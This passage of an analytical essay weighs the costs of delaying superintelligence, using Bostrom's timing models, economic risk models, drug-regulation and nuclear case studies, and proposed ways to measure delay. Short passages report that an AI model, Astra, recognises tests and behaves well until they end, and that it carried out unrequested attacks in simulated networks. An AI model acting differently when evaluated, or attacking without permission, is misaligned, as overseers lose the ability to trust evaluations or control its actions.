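0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Even a delay of 10 million years is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one percentage point. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million" because the future could last longer than a billion years.

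The result depends on giving distant centuries the same weight as our own. If each year counted 1% less than the one before, all future years together would be worth only about 100 present ones, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year. Bostrom thought his conclusion could still hold with some discounting, and many philosophers think it unfair to value people less because they are born later.

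Waiting is also dangerous, because humanity could destroy itself in a nuclear war or with an engineered virus before it builds a superintelligence that might have prevented this. In a simple model of this trade-off that Damon Binder built in 2021, we should wait as long as another year of safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, the model's best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

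A government that fears for its own survival would launch sooner. If it believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would accept an AI risk of about 9%. Binder pointed out that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique lowered the risk from 12% to 8%, the government might launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

### Surgery for people who are already dying

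Bostrom already noted in 2003 that people who hold the person-affecting view have more reason to hurry. People alive today can enjoy a far better future only if it arrives before they die, so anyone who counts only them has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first.

Bostrom published the full calculation 23 years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically.

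His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It uses five quantities:

- *m0* is a person's yearly chance of dying today.
- *m1* is that chance after a successful launch.
- *q0* and *q1* are the quality of life before and after.
- *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone.

If the yearly chance of dying never changes, the average remaining life is 1 divided by that chance. Without superintelligence, a person can therefore expect *q0*/*m0* years, adjusted for quality. With it, a person can expect (1 − *x*) × *q1*/*m1*. Launching now is better if the second amount is larger, which is true when:

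*x* < 1 − (*q0* × *m1*) / (*q1* × *m0*)

Bostrom puts average remaining life today at 40 years. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. If life is no better than now, only longer, the highest acceptable risk is:

1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

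If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average, the limit would be much lower:

1 − 40/60 = 33%

If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

These limits apply only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, not to a pause of a year or two. Few people in the dispute face or want a now-or-never choice. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban with no end date, seem to hope that people will eventually build superintelligence.

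### What a year of waiting has to achieve

If a launch today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, an average of 800 out of 1,000 people would live to enjoy the benefits. Delaying the launch by a year would mean that 2.5% of them, or 25 people, die in the meantime. For an average of 800 of the remaining 975 to enjoy the benefits, the chance of success would have to be 800/975, or 82%, rather than 80%. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. The exact figure is 1.95, because everyone still alive also gets another year of ordinary life.

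The 2.5% comes from Bostrom, who divides 1 by 40 years of remaining life. This assumes that people have a one in forty chance of dying every year at any age, but most people die old. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, 992 of the 1,000 people survive the year, and the risk has to fall by only about 0.6 percentage points to offset the deaths.

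The choice of mortality rate can change the decision. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a year of research would reduce it by 1 percentage point, a tenth of the total. At 2.5% annual mortality, the research would have to reduce the risk by 2.2 points to justify waiting, so launching would be better. At 0.8%, it would have to reduce the risk by only 0.65 points, so waiting would be better. The lower rate is right for a delay of about a year, but too low for a delay of several decades, because the people alive today would grow old and die at a higher rate.

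Bostrom writes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. The table shows how much a year's delay must reduce a 20% risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile for different people. The last four rows assume lives of 1,400 years after a successful launch.

| Whose interests count | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
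| All future generations, if nothing else threatens humanity | About a ten-millionth of a point |
| All future generations, if other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year | 0.08 points |
| A healthy 20-year-old | Any cut at all |
| Everyone alive, at the world's actual death rate | 0.6 points |
| Everyone alive, at Bostrom's 2.5% | 2 points |
| Someone with a 5% chance of dying this year | 4 points |

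By Gan's estimates, a year devoted to safety research would lower the risk by much more than 4 percentage points. These people would therefore disagree about such a pause only if the research achieved far less than he assumes.

### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to:

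(*m0* − *m1*) / (*m0* + *r*)

Here *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 19%, however high it was at the start. The table gives the waiting times from his formula, assuming a life expectancy of 40 years before the launch and 1,400 after it.

| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
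|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough to proceed. If research is very slow, people die during the wait while safety barely improves, so there is little point in waiting unless the risk is extreme. Long waits make sense when research moves at a moderate speed, or when a high risk falls slowly. All of these waits would be longer if the death rate were lower.

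Other assumptions change the length of the wait, though usually not by much. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people value each year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years.

Bostrom doubts that research progresses at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it does, they can test the real one and use it to help with their work, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as they run out of easier problems. An example with invented numbers, starting from a 20% risk and using his 2.5% death rate, shows why a short pause once AGI exists can be worthwhile.

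| Period after AGI exists | Risk falls | Cut in risk | Cut that would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | From 20% to 13.3% | 6.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Next 12 months | From 13.3% to 10.7% | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 12 months after that | From 10.7% to 10.1% | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |

The best pause here lasts 15 months. Bostrom's calculations often give a pause of a few months or a few years. In some of them, speeding up the work before AGI is also worthwhile, because researchers then reach the productive period sooner. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly toward AGI and then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

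He also modeled a series of safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. The developer then does better by following a rule than by fixing a launch date in advance. Under the rule, the developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. The rule helps only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. It would also help much less if the system could recognize a test and behave well until the test ended, as Astra sometimes could.

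Hurrying first and pausing later works only if somebody can stop at the right moment, and Bostrom himself estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead.

### How a pause could go wrong

Even if a perfect pause would help, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real one could do harm. Some are familiar, such as research moving to less careful countries or an early pause making people less willing to pause again. He also raises new ones. Companies could spend their time on paperwork that delays useful products without making dangerous ones safer. If a government exempted national security, research might move into the military. A state strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could become oppressive.

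A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off a plunge into cold water. The officials in charge might always be healthy people who have decades left to live and little to lose by waiting another year. By the time they grow old, younger officials with the same reasons for delay may have replaced them.

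He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but would be harder to design well and to end. An international ban could close some loopholes, but if it worked, nobody anywhere could continue the research, so it would carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

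Most of these dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also mentions possible benefits. For example, a campaign for a pause could bring more money to safety research even if it fails. The list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

### How much extinction risk is wealth worth?

AI may also make people much richer, but extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how this affects the risk we should accept. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones asks how many years we should use it before switching it off for good.

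If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and cuts the chance of survival by 1%, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption. Economists estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, based on what people will pay to avoid danger, so some use of AI makes sense. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive.

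| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half of the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

People usually quote the result in the top row. The Digital Speaker's *AI*, for example, reports that people might accept a one-in-three chance of an AI apocalypse for a 50-fold rise in income. But the other two assumptions are also common in economics, and under them people would accept only a small fraction of that risk. The yearly danger matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, using the AI would be worthwhile only if a year of life were worth less than 5 times a year's consumption. It is worth about 6 times, so nobody should then use the AI, whichever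 row is right.

Bostrom notes that Jones finds a much higher risk acceptable if AI helps people live longer. Extra money benefits people less as they get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause and growth without AI. An error in the code produced answers that weren't the best available. In the corrected version, from August 2025, some pause was best in cases the original had missed. Jones concluded in later work that society spends too little on AI safety even if people care only about themselves.

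### Would it matter if AI replaced us?

Matthew Barnett thinks the usual argument for delay is less utilitarian than it seems. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life on Earth, the whole future would be lost. But if AI killed or replaced humanity, the AIs might fill the galaxy with their own civilization. If they were conscious and lived well, a strict utilitarian would have no reason to prefer human descendants to them.

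Barnett concludes that most people who use Bostrom's 2003 argument to defend a delay also assume that the human species matters for its own sake, which he regards as favoritism towards one's own species. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but many of them would also die of disease if AI arrived late. He thinks that if we count only those people, developing AI quickly looks better when the risk is low, for example below 15%.

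Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay in other ways, by arguing that AIs might not be conscious or might create a great deal of suffering. But he complains that people who call for delay rarely give evidence for either claim. Critics replied that he had given no evidence that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one, and that he couldn't leave the other side to disprove it. He answered that nobody knows which would be better, so there is no reason to assume that ours would be.

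He is right that the argument needs another premise, but a weak one is enough. Suppose we expected an AI civilization to be, on average, 99% as valuable as a human one. Losing the human future would then be only 1% as bad as before, and one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of 100,000 years instead of 10 million. That is still far longer than anyone has proposed. The argument fails only if we expect AIs to do at least as well as our descendants.

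That seems hard to believe of AIs that have just killed eight billion people, though their later history could be better. One commenter said that he values human civilization more and includes this in his own idea of what is good. Barnett's argument can't show that this preference is a mistake, only that strict utilitarianism doesn't require it.

### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shocked some people who had learned about extinction risk from him. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, replied in *Full speed ahead!*. He found it strange that Bostrom, who had written *Astronomical Waste*, left future generations for a later paper. He also suspected that Bostrom, if challenged, could say he had only worked out what one moral view implies.

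Bostrom said something like this in an online discussion of the paper. He wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more complex view and is therefore worth studying by itself. He also states in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy. This is a fair defense of the mathematics but a weaker defense of the comparison with surgery, because Bostrom presents that comparison as right without limiting it to people who accept his assumptions.

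One attraction of the person-affecting view, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes, is that nobody is worse off if a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy. The view is usually defended on the grounds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. But *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* points out that, by the same reasoning, it isn't bad to create people who will be miserable. An AI that spared everyone alive but made all later generations suffer would then have wronged nobody who counts. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by holding that we must not create miserable people, although we have no duty to create happy ones.

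Another reader found a disturbing consequence of the 97% limit. The formula gives the same answer for these two choices:

- There is a 97% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives 1,400 years.
- 97% of people die for certain, and the other 3% live 1,400 years.

In both cases people would live another 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now. Most people would be horrified by the proposal to kill 97% of humanity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because under the proposal the surviving 3% could still have children.

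Bostrom replied that the formula shows only what would raise average life expectancy, not what would be acceptable. It leaves out how unequally the years are shared and the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He also saw a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to progress.

The reader answered that in his more careful models, too, the best launch time carries a very high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone and an average life of 774 years. Launching after 40 years would cut the risk to 6%, and the average life would still be 507 years, even though many people would have died waiting.

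A small concern for future generations can halve the risk of catastrophe that we should accept. Suppose existing people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect later generations. In the same example, they could wait nearly 22 years instead of 8.8, which would cut the risk from 32% to 16%. They would still live 697 years on average.

Häggström thinks most people want more than their own well-being. He expects they would think it mad to accept a high chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom thinks people's feelings for their families roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. But many people also want humanity to continue after them, and hardly anyone wants the opposite, so this wish doesn't cancel out in the same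 way.

Bostrom doubts that the wish is very strong in practice. Governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave future citizens large debts. His critics answered that governments also plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Spending less on future people than on ourselves also doesn't mean that we don't care whether there are any.

Häggström's most practical objection concerns consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before superintelligence is launched, though he wouldn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more awkward, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and one patient can't give it for others.

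A vote wouldn't resolve the conflict, however. A healthy young majority could vote to wait while a dying minority wanted to take the chance. Still, there is a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a delay. A failed launch would kill people who had refused the risk and had decades left to live, whereas people who die of an illness during a delay die of something that already threatened them.

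### Doubts about lives of 1,400 years

The 97% limit assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone more than a thousand years. But it might fail to cure ageing, or its owners might keep the cure for themselves. If only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest still got 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. A 10% chance that everyone gets the longer life gives the same result. Even someone who very much doubts the cure would therefore have to accept an enormous risk, because the possible gain is so large.

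Doubts about how much AI would extend life matter more when we compare launching now with launching next year. If success would bring an average life of 60 years instead of 1,400, people would lose little by waiting. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk of catastrophe by only about a third of a percentage point, even with 2.5% of people dying during that year.

How much risk to accept also depends on how much people value the extra centuries. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics to account for the declining value of extra years, but the decline is mild. With his usual figure and no discount for time, someone with 40 years left should accept a bet with equal chances of immediate death and another 102 years of life. Anyone who would refuse that bet should accept less risk from AI than his models suggest. Some people might say that about 70 years is a full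 life and that more would add little. Bostrom replies that old age now brings pain, weakness and loneliness, and that people restored to youth might want to live much longer.

Bostrom's simplest formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers thought this too hopeful, since a hostile AI, or people who controlled an obedient one, could keep others alive in misery. If that is likely, the acceptable risk is lower. But he also argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of building one could be higher than 97%.

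Some of his critics wanted him to consider other ways of extending life, since medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. He agrees that this would be a good reason to wait longer. If we became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm existing people no more than a delay of about 10 years would at today's death rates.

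## What evidence could show which cost was larger

Losses from delay are frequent and mostly small, so researchers can count some of them, whereas a catastrophe happens once or not at all, and data about it may come too late to help anyone.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if AI had carried a 6.4% risk of catastrophe every month, there would have been a 5% chance of avoiding one for the 45 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026. By the usual statistical standard, we can therefore rule out monthly risks above 6.4%, but not lower ones. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a month in the same way would take 250 years without a catastrophe, and stronger models could be more dangerous than those released so far.

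Critics of caution have to show that the warnings delayed useful systems, and that people lost more by waiting than they gained in safety. Evidence that the systems would have launched on the same schedule without the warnings would count against them. Critics of the race between laboratories have to find decisions that a laboratory without rivals would have made differently, and show that those decisions added danger. OpenAI's shorter safety tests are partial evidence, but nobody has shown what the extra months of testing would have revealed. People who say the warnings started the race have to show that other founders and investors would have started it much later.

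Economists have had to make the same kind of claim, about what would have happened otherwise, for slow drug approval and closed nuclear plants.

### New drugs in America after 1962

Until 1962, American drug companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress then required proof that it worked, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over human trials, and removed the time limit on the agency's decisions. The law passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in babies, mostly outside the United States.

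Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a formula linking the number of new drugs each year to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. With figures from later years, the formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

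Next he estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients beyond their price. One year's new drugs gave patients $51.9 million of such value annually before the law and $9.9 million after it, a difference of $42 million. Drugs stay in use for a long time, so he added up all the future losses, discounted at 10% a year:

$42 million / 0.10 = $420 million lost for each year the law was in force

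Peltzman concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs before the 1962 law, so the law could have saved them little. If many new drugs had been useless, doctors should have given them up after trying them, but drugs introduced in 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. His final estimate was that the law caused a net loss of roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, similar to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

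The main weakness is that he blamed the law for everything his formula couldn't explain. Companies might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made them more careful even without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore used Britain as a comparison in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. British companies worked with the same science and had also lived through thalidomide, but until 1971 they didn't have to prove that a drug worked.

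Between 1960–61 and the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If American research would otherwise have declined as much as British research, the law accounts for the rest:

5.9 / 2.8 = 2.1

By this rough calculation, the law doubled the cost of developing a drug, and other causes nearly tripled it. Grabowski and colleagues estimated more carefully that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3. These estimates may be too low, because British companies that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy the American law too.

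Peltzman's article left out drug safety. In a separate analysis, described in Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman weighed delayed cures against occasional disasters like thalidomide. He thought Americans would probably be better off with faster cures, even if that meant more such disasters. Seidman calls the analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

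At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman refused, because his estimate also covered drugs that companies had never developed. "Well, then you have no case at all, do you?" Nelson replied. At the same hearing, Peltzman cited unpublished work by the pharmacologist William Wardell comparing the drugs on sale in the two countries. In 1974, an FDA official withdrew the agency's earlier claims that American patients had missed nothing.

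Practolol, a British heart medicine, was one of the drugs in that argument. Doctors later found that it could badly damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. The benefit of caution can therefore take years to appear, even when doctors can examine the individual patients who were harmed.

The cost of delay also depends on what people are waiting for. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent working paper, finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A vaccine in a pandemic helps far more people each month than the average new drug, so no single figure for the cost of slow approval would fit both.

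### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen nuclear reactors within months and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants, along with fuel prices, weather and electricity demand, and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures.

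Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers put the total cost at about $12 billion a year:

| Cost of the closures | Per year |
|---|---|
| More than 1,100 deaths from air pollution, valued at $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion |
| More expensive electricity production | $1.6 billion |

They valued the reduction in accidents and nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if they assumed that each unit of nuclear power cost society ten times as much.

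The published version (2022) lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The largest item, the cost of deaths, was already uncertain in the working paper. It fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion when the researchers used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions.

Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that the study counts pollution deaths only in Germany, though the smoke crosses borders. It adds that the benefit of closing the reactors depends on how likely one thinks an accident is. One of the study's researchers agrees in *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) that this benefit is hard to measure.

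Still, we can work out how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to break even. Suppose a nuclear disaster costs €500 billion, within the range of estimates for Fukushima that Jarvis and colleagues cite. To be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to remove a 0.6% to 1.6% yearly risk of such a disaster. Across ten reactors, that is one disaster for every 600 to 1,700 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors have together run for close to 20,000 years and had two disasters on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 10,000 years. At that rate, a German disaster would have to cost 6 to 16 times as much as assumed for the closures to break even.

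### What AI lacks

The drug law and the reactor closures each had a clear starting date. Peltzman had 15 years of data from before the law, and Jarvis and colleagues had a little over a year from before the closures. They could count drugs or units of electricity and put a price on them. Warnings about AI have grown louder over twenty years, so there is no clear earlier period to compare against. A new model may also do things no earlier model did, which makes it hard to measure how much AI a delay withheld.

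Neither study measured the benefit of caution nearly as well as its cost. Peltzman's main estimate omitted safety, and the German study took its figures for accident risk from earlier research. This gap matters less for reactors, because the closures would look expensive even if the estimate of accident risk were far off. For AI, the disputed risk is the main reason for caution, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate it.

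Drug regulators have reason to pay more attention to the harm from approving a drug than to the harm from delaying one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize drug approvals but he couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman notes that the people a drug injures are easier to identify than those it helps. With AI, the bias could go either way. Headlines about an accident draw attention to the harm from releasing a model, but customers complain about a late model long before anyone can point to a catastrophe that the delay prevented.

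### Five ways to study AI

Researchers could use existing release dates and test scores to compare OpenAI's progress before and after its 2026 pauses with progress at Google and Anthropic. But at Epoch AI's rate of 15 points a year, an 11-day pause would reduce OpenAI's gain by less than half a point, which is too little to notice. The rivals are also a poor comparison because Anthropic paused some of its own work that summer, and any competitor may have changed its plans when it heard about OpenAI's pauses. Internal logs of how many experiments each laboratory finished per week would show a short pause much more clearly. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to admit could collect these logs.

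Economists could study places that got a model at different dates. Italy's ban on ChatGPT allowed one such study, and the late arrival of Bard and Meta's assistant in Europe could allow others. They could compare similar companies on either side of a border, using payrolls, sales or records of computer code. The main flaw is that people without the new product usually had another chatbot. Such a study would also miss the benefits of scientific discoveries, because a drug that researchers in Boston find with AI will eventually help patients in Milan too.

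Assigning access by lottery would give better evidence than comparing places on either side of a border. When OpenAI launched Astra, it gave only a small group access to the model's most advanced hacking capabilities. If too many qualified security teams apply next time, OpenAI could choose among them at random and compare how many flaws the selected and unselected teams repair over the next three months. That would measure the benefit of early access fairly well, but only for the kind of team that applies.

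**Internal documents and court records.** The emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show what its founders feared in 2015. Similar records could show whether a launch date moved after a safety review, after a call from a regulator or because a model kept crashing. In drug regulation, inside accounts point to a cause of delay that Peltzman's formula could not have identified. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had the power to block heart medicines. The agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

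Documents are less reliable evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Stated reasons can be self-serving, and lawyers release the emails that help their case. The most useful records would be plans a company made before it knew about a problem, because nobody wrote them to justify a later delay.

**Expert estimates of what would have happened otherwise.** Christiano and Habryka gave estimates that differed several-fold for how far ChatGPT had moved the date of powerful AI. A larger survey could ask many specialists, separately and anonymously, when a model like GPT-4 would have appeared without OpenAI or without the pause letter. The survey would show how much specialists disagree, but nobody could ever check their answers, and many have worked for one of the companies or campaigned against them, which could bias their estimates.

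Conditional forecasts would at least test forecasters' judgment. Before a company finishes its safety tests, forecasters could predict one release date if the model passes and another if it fails. Only one forecast in each pair could be checked, but over dozens of launches researchers would learn whose forecasts deserve trust. They could then give more weight to those forecasters' opinions about 2015 or 2023.

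Airlines and regulators learn from incidents in which nobody died, because these are much more common than crashes. AI laboratories could likewise report every time an agent left its test environment or acted without permission, and give the cause. If most incidents followed a shortened test or a refused request for more staff, that would support critics of the AI race.

A rising number of reports might only mean that agents are doing more work or that companies have become more honest. Researchers therefore need the rate per run, which the UK's AI Security Institute has begun to provide. In the institute's simulated network, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs. If a month of safety work cut that to 20%, about 340 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. But Astra can often detect that it is being tested, so the improvement might not carry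 over to real work. Nobody knows how much a lower rate of unrequested attacks would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

### What frightening messages do

Warnings can cause delay only if they change what somebody does, but experiments have mostly measured their effect on people's opinions. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

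The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern overall. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias and false information. We can learn little about delay from this result, because the researchers asked people what they thought and didn't track whether they used AI less afterwards.

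An experiment could test whether warnings about AI reduce chatbot use. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read headlines with or without such warnings, then check their chatbot records a month later, with their consent. Detecting a fall from 50% to 48% in the share of people who use a chatbot would require nearly 10,000 people in each group. Even then, the results might not show the effect of hearing warnings for years, because the volunteers would have read only a few headlines once.

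The existing evidence on whether warnings reduced AI use is weak, but it doesn't suggest a large effect. Chatbots gained users between March and July 2026, and American doctors became more positive about AI during years of loud warnings, though both increases might have been faster without the warnings. OpenAI's revenue barely grew in the two months after the September calls for pacing. The calls may have scared customers away, but OpenAI's new model also disappointed them.

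Economists could measure how investors react to a prominent warning by comparing the share prices of chip and AI companies with the rest of the market in the hours after it. But warnings often come with news about what AI can do. If Nvidia's shares rose after Amodei said that AI was helping to build its successors, investors might have ignored his fear and bought because of the progress he described.

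Fear can change policy after a disaster. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the days and weeks after Fukushima, and the government took eight reactors offline almost immediately. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, which had won a phase-out plan a decade earlier. Years of warnings may therefore have little visible effect until an accident gives people a reason to act on them. A study that covers only the weeks after each AI warning would miss this delayed effect.

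### A ledger of the two costs

Four quantities determine whether a delay did more good than harm. The last column gives invented middle values for a worked example.

| Quantity | How well we can know it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Months of delay the warnings caused | Estimable, from company records and comparisons | 3 months |
| Benefit lost per month | Measured for today's chatbots, estimable for some medical tools, a matter of judgment for future cures | 100,000 lives |
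| Fall in the risk of catastrophe per month of delay | A matter of judgment, though tests and near misses can inform it | 0.01 percentage points |
| Value placed on a catastrophe | A matter of judgment | 8 billion lives |

The measured part of the benefit is small. In the earlier calculation, withholding a better chatbot for three months cost American users at most about $3.1 billion a month. At the German study's $7.9 million per life, that equals about 390 lives a month. The 100,000 in the example therefore depends almost entirely on hoped-for medical advances. That figure is about an eighth of the number of people who die of cancer worldwide each month.

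With these values, a three-month delay results in 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 deaths and prevents an expected 3 × 0.0001 × 8 billion = 2.4 million. The next table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 2.4 million | Wait |
| Delay of 1 month | 100,000 | 800,000 | Wait |
| Delay of 12 months | 1.2 million | 9.6 million | Wait |
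| Benefit of 10,000 lives a month | 30,000 | 2.4 million | Wait |
| Benefit of 5 million lives a month, nearly all deaths | 15 million | 2.4 million | Go ahead |
| Risk falls by 0.001 points a month | 300,000 | 240,000 | Go ahead |
| Risk falls by 0.9 points a month | 300,000 | 216 million | Wait |
| Risk rises by 0.01 points a month | 300,000 | −2.4 million | Go ahead |
| Catastrophe also costs 8 trillion future lives | 300,000 | 2.4 billion | Wait |

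The length of the delay doesn't change whether its benefits or its harms were larger, because it multiplies both equally. Critics and defenders of the AI risk community argue a great deal about how many months of delay it caused, but the number only affects how much good or harm it did. If the warnings instead brought AI forward, the gains and losses trade places.

The monthly benefit changes the choice only if it exceeds 800,000 lives, nearly as many as cancer kills worldwide each month. A catastrophe is far worse if we count future generations, but that is a reason to wait only if waiting makes the catastrophe less likely. If waiting makes it more likely, for example because a reckless rival takes the lead, the harm to future generations is a reason to hurry.

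The change in risk per month therefore matters most, and we know the least about it. In the example, waiting is right if each month lowers the risk by more than 0.00125 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000. No study could detect so small a change. But Gan estimates that the first month of a well-used pause would lower the risk by about 700 times that amount, even starting from a total risk of only 10%. If research showed that the true figure is at least a hundredth of his, waiting would still be right in this example. If research showed that pauses mostly help less careful companies catch up, waiting would be wrong however few people it harmed.
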